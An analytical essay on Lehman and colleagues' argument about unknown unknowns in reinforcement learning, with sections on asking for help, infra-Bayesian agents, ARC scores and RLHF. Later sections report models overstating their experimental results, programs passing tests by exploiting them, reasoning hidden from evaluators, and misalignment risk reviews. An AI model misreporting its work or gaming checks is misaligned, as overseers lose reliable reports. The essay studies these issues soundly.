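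$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With one error per 1,000 calls and *k* = 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion moves, so the whole task fails about once in a thousand attempts. This holds only if the calls err independently. If they all give the same wrong answer for a move, that answer wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, and the first two votes on a move were then less often both wrong.

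The paper's other example, Russian roulette, still supports part of its argument. Suppose an agent can play a round for a prize of 1, with a one in six chance of death, or sit out and receive 0.5. If each round is a separate episode and death merely ends it, playing earns 0.83 on average, so the agent learns to play. Over a single life of 100 rounds, always playing earns about 5 on average, while always sitting out earns 50. The rounds are independent, and playing is disastrous only because death is permanent. Standard RL would learn to sit out if the developer made the whole life one episode, but the agent would have to die many times in training first.

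### Unfamiliar situations

The mushroom agent failed because its network guessed confidently about a species that fell between familiar ones. A developer could instead train the agent in many simulated forests, each with new species, some of them deadly. The agent could then learn that unfamiliar mushrooms are dangerous. The developer would have to foresee that new mushrooms will turn up, but not which ones, which is less foresight than the example suggests.

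This would be a form of meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly. Lehman and colleagues argue that the usual version doesn't really teach an agent how to learn. The new tasks come from the same family as the training tasks, so the best strategy is to take a few actions to identify the task, then carry out a solution the agent already knows. A robot trained on thousands of similar mazes needs to identify the type of maze, but it isn't rewarded for being able to learn anything other than mazes.

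Lehman and his co-authors are right that the training objective doesn't require a general ability to learn. But it doesn't prevent one either, and a network without room for thousands of separate solutions may do better with a general procedure. They themselves describe in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from their prompt, as a possible case of meta-learning that emerged without anyone training for it directly.

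They find three other fields insufficient. Robust RL protects against types of disturbance the designer has chosen, but a new kind of road user isn't just a noisy version of a familiar one. (Some work that uses Knight's name has the same limit. *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (Li, Fei and Fei, 2025) assumes that the size of random fluctuations lies within a known interval, which is ambiguity.) Continual learning concentrates on keeping old skills while acquiring new ones. Open-world recognition can tell that an object belongs to no known category, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do next. Someone who leaves a strange mushroom alone only misses a meal, but a car that stops for a strange object on a motorway could cause a crash.

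### Asking for help

One general response to an unfamiliar situation is to ask for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) begin with a criticism much like Lehman's, that nearly all of learning theory assumes agents can recover from any error. They illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without a further assumption.

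They assume the agent can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current state. The agent mostly acts by itself and asks when a state is far from anything it has seen. They measure success by regret, which is the reward the mentor would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. They prove that average regret and the rate of asking both approach zero over time, even with infinitely many states, permanent mistakes and no resets. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) found that in general an algorithm either keeps asking forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn.

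This is the best defence of the field against the charge of ignoring irreversible loss. The mushroom eater would show the new species to an experienced forager, and no one would have needed to list the species beforehand. The proof has three limits:

- **Similarity.** It assumes that similar states call for similar actions. If the agent measures only the size and thickness of caps, a deadly species can look exactly like an edible one, and the agent won't ask.
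- **The mentor's knowledge.** Regret is relative to the mentor, so if the mushroom is new to everyone, the agent may do as well as its mentor and still die.
- **Speed.** If a state has *n* features, the bound on total regret over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Halving the bound on average regret takes about 64 times as many steps with two features, and about 2²⁰² times as many with 100.

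### New states and new actions

Two later papers address Knightian uncertainty in RL directly, and neither cites Lehman and colleagues. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, are concerned with unawareness. Their agent starts out aware of only some states, and its set of known states grows whenever it arrives somewhere new. It then has to estimate how good each action is in a state it knows nothing about, and it uses the average for that action over the states it already knows:

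$$Q_{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_t|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}_t}Q(s,a)$$

Here 𝒮ₜ is the set of known states after *t* episodes, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in state *s*.

The learning algorithm's estimates must never be too low, or it might neglect a good option. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume a "homeland condition": an unknown state is very probably no better than the average known one. They prove that, under these assumptions, the agent very probably finds every state in the first √*T* of its *T* episodes, and that its regret grows about as slowly as that of algorithms that know all the states from the start.

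This would not save the mushroom eater. Suppose that of ten known species, nine are worth 1 to eat and one is worth 0, and that leaving a mushroom is always worth 0.5. Eating is worth 0.9 on average, so the agent eats the new mushroom. If it hadn't, the algorithm would later have pushed the agent to eat it, because the algorithm gives every untried action in a known state a bonus equal to the maximum reward for an episode. The homeland condition doesn't help, because it limits how good the unknown can be but not how bad.

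The agent in the model survives its experiments because it returns to its starting point after each episode. The proof also assumes that any action can lead from any state to any other, which rules out permanent traps. The action set is fixed too, so the agent can find new mushrooms but can't come up with the idea of testing one on a small area of skin.

Fifteen years before Zhu and colleagues presented what they call the first mathematical model of unknown unknowns in RL, Halpern and colleagues had modelled an agent that is unaware of some of its own actions. Their agent has an "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new one. Whether it can learn to act well depends on how the chance of discovery changes as it keeps trying. Suppose one action remains hidden and the *t*-th attempt reveals it with probability 1/(*t* + 1)². The agent then has a 50% chance of never finding it, however long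 it tries. If the probability is instead 1/(*t* + 1), the agent is certain to find it eventually. This partly resembles the search for an idea nobody has had. But exploring in this model never changes the agent's state, so the agent can waste time exploring but can't die from it.

### Planning for the worst case

The other paper deals with ambiguity. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020. The usual guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, which is unlikely in an open world. An infra-Bayesian agent can decline to put probabilities on some of its hypotheses, and it picks the policy π whose worst case is best:

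$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)\in\Psi}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f\mid\pi]+b\big)$$

Ψ is the set of hypotheses, and *f* is the total reward. Each hypothesis has a probability distribution μ and a weight λ. The number *b* represents value from possibilities that the agent's observations have ruled out. Including it keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

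The main test was a "trap bandit", a game with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents did, and those in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
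|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it lost reward by needlessly avoiding the better arm. If the medians are a rough guide to the averages, it beats a Bayesian who expects 1% of worlds to be risky when more than about 6% actually are. So its caution is useful for someone who has little idea how common traps are, but it sacrifices a lot of reward for someone who has good reason to think they are rare.

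The agent could account for a possible trap from the start because its designers had included that hypothesis in the set. It would leave the unfamiliar mushroom alone if "deadly" were on its list, but it wouldn't be prepared for a mushroom that is dangerous just to touch.

The theory can do somewhat better than this because a hypothesis can be a partial description. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the agent knew only that one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 even if an opponent sets the probabilities within those ranges. A Bayesian who thought every combination equally likely would also choose that arm. A partial hypothesis can therefore cover causes that nobody has imagined, as spare fuel does, provided that their effects stay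 within known limits. So far the agent handles only small sets of hypotheses in problems without changing states, so it is still far from being able to control a robot.

### Whether anyone can formalise the problem

Lehman and colleagues consider the possibility that mathematics can't capture robustness to unknown unknowns. They argue that a formal statement of the problem can't be necessary, because evolution produced this robustness without one. Because researchers organise machine learning's subfields around formal problems, they could easily overlook a problem that has no formal statement.

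The argument from evolution is correct but doesn't settle much. Birds flew without a theory of aerodynamics, and engineers still found the theory useful. The point about subfields is more plausible, but it fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Lehman and his co-authors note that the success of large language models may already be an example of progress from relying less on formal problem statements. If so, the gaps in the formalisms explain less of why current systems are fragile.

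"Formalising" could also mean two different things. One is writing down the content of a surprise in advance, which nobody can do. The other is making assumptions about its consequences, such as that the agent can recover, that a mentor will know what to do, or that losses stay within limits, and then proving what follows. Plaut and colleagues formalise in the second sense, and prove that an agent can cope with states nobody has described. Mathematics can't show whether their assumptions hold in a particular open world, and Lehman and his co-authors are most justified in being sceptical about this.

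Evolution also needs assumptions. A single animal facing the Heaven or Hell problem can only guess, but if a population splits between the two actions, some members are sure to reach Heaven while the others end up in Hell. This solution requires no foresight, and it's easy to state formally if we treat the population as the agent.

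## What the argument implies for large models and AI safety

Lehman and colleagues raise the objection that foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses, seem to be a counterexample to their argument. Their training follows the formalisms that supposedly leave no room for surprises, yet these models cope with an enormous range of requests. Lehman and colleagues answer that the internet covers so much of life that a large network can handle most new requests by interpolation, which means combining material from its training data at a high level of abstraction. That is enough for "business-as-usual situations", but they expect failures to remain where the training data offer little precedent. Their examples include invented references, agents that break down, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

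They also concede that the failures of current models are "a moving target", which makes their answer hard to test. One can explain a model's success at a new task by saying that its training data must have contained something similar, and its failure by saying that the task was truly new. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the same difficulty in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she says she doesn't know how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything".

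A fair test would need to define what counts as new before anyone sees the results. Researchers could collect tasks that first appeared after a model's training ended, pair them with familiar tasks that people find equally hard, and compare the failure rates. The authors' answer implies that models will fail more often on the new tasks and that the gap will persist as models grow. The answer would be wrong if the gap closed for many kinds of novelty without any change in how developers train models.

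### Driving in a new country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues called it "exceedingly ambitious" to take a driving policy trained only in the United States and use it in Britain without further training. Wayve, a British company, has tried the reverse, taking its model from Britain to the United States. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the model did worse at first on American roads, then improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and fortyfold after another 400. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that it then approached its British performance. Lehman and colleagues' assessment was therefore about right for that model, although eight weeks of data collection closed most of the gap.

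Nuro, an American company, has come closest to their example. In March 2026 it said its cars were driving in Tokyo, where traffic keeps left, without any training on Japanese data (Claims Journal, 2026). Safety operators were present. On its website, Nuro also describes a campaign to collect data in Japan and train on left-hand traffic, so the claim can only be true of a version of the software trained without that data.

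Wayve's larger claims are more about new cities than new countries. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that Wayve took one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities, and only sparse data from other companies for about 42. But its fleets had already gathered data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so the model had been trained on traffic on both sides of the road. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says the total later passed 500 cities, with training data from over 70 countries. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has relied more on local preparation. Taxi drivers from Nihon Kotsu have driven Waymo vehicles around Tokyo to collect the data Waymo needs to adapt its system.

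Broad data seem to explain most of this result, as the authors' answer would suggest. But people supervised the Nuro and Wayve drives, so the number of cities is weak evidence of how the cars would handle surprises alone. Even in London, Wayve's home city, a person sat ready to intervene when Uber and Wayve opened the first self-driving taxi service there, as the Associated Press reported in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). It would be more useful to know how often the supervisors had to take over, and why.

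The example itself is also imperfect, because everyone knows that the British drive on the left and any developer can prepare for it. The paper has a better example elsewhere, in which a car mistakes traffic lights on the back of a trailer for working ones. Few people would think of that before it happened.

### The ARC puzzles

ARC is a series of tests by François Chollet that measure how well a system learns skills its training did not cover. Lehman and colleagues use it as evidence because a new kind of task is in effect an unknown unknown for the model. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet (2026) introduced the third version, which consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

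An early version of OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI in December 2024, before the paper came out. The table shows scores on the other two versions. The competition scores come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The others come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

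| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 | Best competition entry | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

When Astra could keep its reasoning, it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went, and used those rules to plan.

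The model worked out unfamiliar games faster than most people, which is evidence against the authors' answer that standard training gives agents no reason to learn how to learn. They could reply that the games share a fixed format, which developers can practise on using the public examples. ARC Prize itself points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. Both points are true, but they also illustrate the moving target, because the same could have been said of the puzzles when the authors chose them as evidence.

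Some of the earlier failures also came from lost memory rather than a blind spot in the mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next and compress long histories. For Astra, memory mattered more than effort. It scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting with its earlier reasoning preserved, and 62.7% at the highest setting without it. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the failures left over after scaling may reveal what robustness to the unforeseen contributes to intelligence, but in this case some of those failures occurred because the models lost their earlier reasoning.

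Lehman and his co-authors also contrast practising many anticipated situations in parallel with adapting to one new challenge after another. There is some evidence that models are getting better at the second. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes a test in which models play a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially with practice. But playing one game ten times is much easier than dealing with different surprises over a lifetime.

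### Proofs and research

Two results from October 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same month, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

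The ease of checking explains part of the difference. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof, which a perfect checker will identify. If each attempt at a training method has the same odds but needs an experiment costing $1,000, $5,000 pays for five attempts and a 0.5% chance of success.

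It doesn't explain everything, because experiments also produce checkable results. Epoch's models had access to their results and still overstated them in their write-ups. A conjecture also has a precise statement, and the rules of logic stay the same while someone works on it. In that sense mathematics is a closed world, however original the proofs are. As with invasive species, we also hear more about the successes than about the problems on which models made no progress.

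The proofs are evidence against describing the models' work as "interpolation", because a definition broad enough to include these proofs would also include nearly all of human mathematics. But we can learn little from them about how a model would respond if the problem changed while it was working.

### Knowing when it doesn't know

An agent that recognises its own ignorance can at least stop or ask for help. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures something close to this with a test called AA-Omniscience. It looks at the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm published these rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* in October 2026 and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* in November:

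| Model | Effort setting | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

Such a wide spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on choices developers make, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose that in training a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *c*, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* gains from guessing whenever

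$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining to answer. If a wrong answer also earns 0, the model can maximize its expected score by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A developer can therefore encourage caution within the ordinary RL formalism by changing the reward.

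A low rate is not enough, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The questions are also known unknowns, because each one specifies what the model has to know. The test doesn't cover the harder task of noticing a danger that nobody has asked about.

Lehman and colleagues suggest that prompting might help, because language models were probably trained on Knight's work and may have learned something about the problem. They doubt that reasoning alone will be enough, since someone can reason carefully from a list of possibilities that leaves out the one that matters.

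### Human feedback and original answers

The authors make a more specific prediction about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer *A* to answer *B* is

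$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. But the comparisons determine the scores only for answers similar to those people have already seen. A correct and highly original answer may be out-of-distribution for the reward model, which could then give it a low score. The language model would then learn to avoid such answers. Lehman and colleagues think the same problem arises when another language model judges the answers.

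They propose to test this by extending an existing benchmark for reward models with solutions that are unusual but objectively correct. A good version would pair each one with a wrong but conventionally written solution of similar length and polish. The prediction would be right if reward models ranked the wrong answer higher much more often in these pairs than in pairs where both answers were conventional.

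RLHF has another bias against originality, which would remain even with a perfect reward model. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting away from its starting point π₀. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for this objective gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a standard answer starts out 100,000 times as likely as an original one, the original answer needs a score about 11.5β higher to become equally likely.

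An automatic proof checker gives full marks to any valid proof, however strange, so the prediction doesn't apply where developers can use one. But the model still has to happen to produce the original answer before it can earn the reward. In programming, the checker is often a set of tests, and a program can pass them by exploiting something the test writers never considered. The reward then depends on what they foresaw rather than on what people liked in the past. For tasks such as giving medical advice or planning a city, no complete checker exists.

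### Three recommendations for safety research

Lehman and colleagues recommend that safety researchers do three things:

1. Acknowledge that new situations come from the creativity of other agents.
2. Give up on anticipating and training for every possible change.
3. Train systems to recognise unforeseen situations and adapt to them as they happen.

The first point is sound and applies particularly to language models, whose users keep inventing new applications and attacks, and whose output changes the internet, to which everyone else then adjusts. The second point is easy to misread. Lehman and co-authors still want developers to foresee what they can, and object only to relying on foresight.

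Lehman and his co-authors mainly criticise anticipate-and-train, which for large models means collecting as much varied data as possible and hoping that a model trained on it will generalise well enough. Developers can extend this with red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make the model misbehave and developers then train it to resist the ones they find. Lehman and his co-authors regard red-teaming as another round of the same approach. It fixes known weaknesses but doesn't necessarily make the model better at handling new ones.

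Statistics can say something about what the testers have missed. A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next discovery will be of a new kind:

$$P(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of discoveries}}$$

If testers record 1,000 successful attacks, and 50 kinds of attack have turned up only once, the next successful attack has about a 5% chance of being a new kind. Testers can make this estimate without describing the missing kinds, but it assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. Once developers patch the common weaknesses, attackers have a reason to look elsewhere, and the estimate no longer holds.

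The third recommendation has a drawback that Lehman and his co-authors don't discuss. If a system can change freely after deployment, the results of earlier tests may no longer apply to it. Astra's games show a related problem on a small scale. In the standard set-up, the model carried its plans forward in notes that the testers could read. It did far better when it could also keep its reasoning, but ARC Prize could not see that reasoning.

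It would help to separate recognising a new situation from adapting to it. A system that pauses or asks a person when it notices something unfamiliar stays closer to what its developers tested than one that rewrites its own methods. Where pausing is dangerous, as on a motorway, developers could allow a limited set of responses and test those. This gives up some of the flexibility Lehman and his co-authors admire in animals, but an animal that fails usually harms fewer others than a faulty model running in thousands of copies.

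A review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, is an example of safety assurance when nobody can list every danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR responded in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

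A safety argument based on a model's limited capability suits this kind of uncertainty. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it doesn't matter which bad goal it has, even if nobody has thought of that goal. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and people can misjudge what a model is able to do. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months, and changing just two settings had tripled one model's score. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the assessment often, with the model in the most capable set-up that anyone is likely to use.

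### Uncertainty about advanced AI itself

Lehman and colleagues end their discussion of safety by arguing that machine-learning researchers are themselves in Knightian uncertainty about what a machine much smarter than people would be like and what it would do to society. They expect everyone to be surprised by what happens, whatever people now believe, but they suggest broadening attempts to foresee the risks rather than discouraging them.

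Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, accepts that inventions are hard to predict, as the example of the wheel shows, but sees this as a reason for humility and not for ignoring the possibility that machines will build something smarter than people. He is replying to the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who argued in a recent video that there is no rational basis for concern about this because nobody can specify the steps by which it would happen. Häggström objects that nobody knows exactly how to build any technology that doesn't exist yet, so the same reasoning would have made it irrational to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

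Uncertainty alone doesn't justify alarm either. We remember Rutherford's remark because Szilard turned out to be right, but many confident dismissals of other technologies were correct. Not knowing what advanced AI will be like doesn't show that it will probably be disastrous. A case for concern needs other premises, such as evidence about how current systems behave or an argument about how much harm a failure would do.

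Häggström offers an argument of the second kind. Trial and error has worked well for earlier technologies because, when an inventor died in a plane crash, others survived to improve the design. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. That premise is disputable, but if it is right, it also limits diversify-and-filter, the strategy Lehman and colleagues prefer, because that strategy works only if some candidates survive each failure. To avoid a failure that nobody survives, people would have to rely on foresight, the ability Lehman and colleagues trust least.
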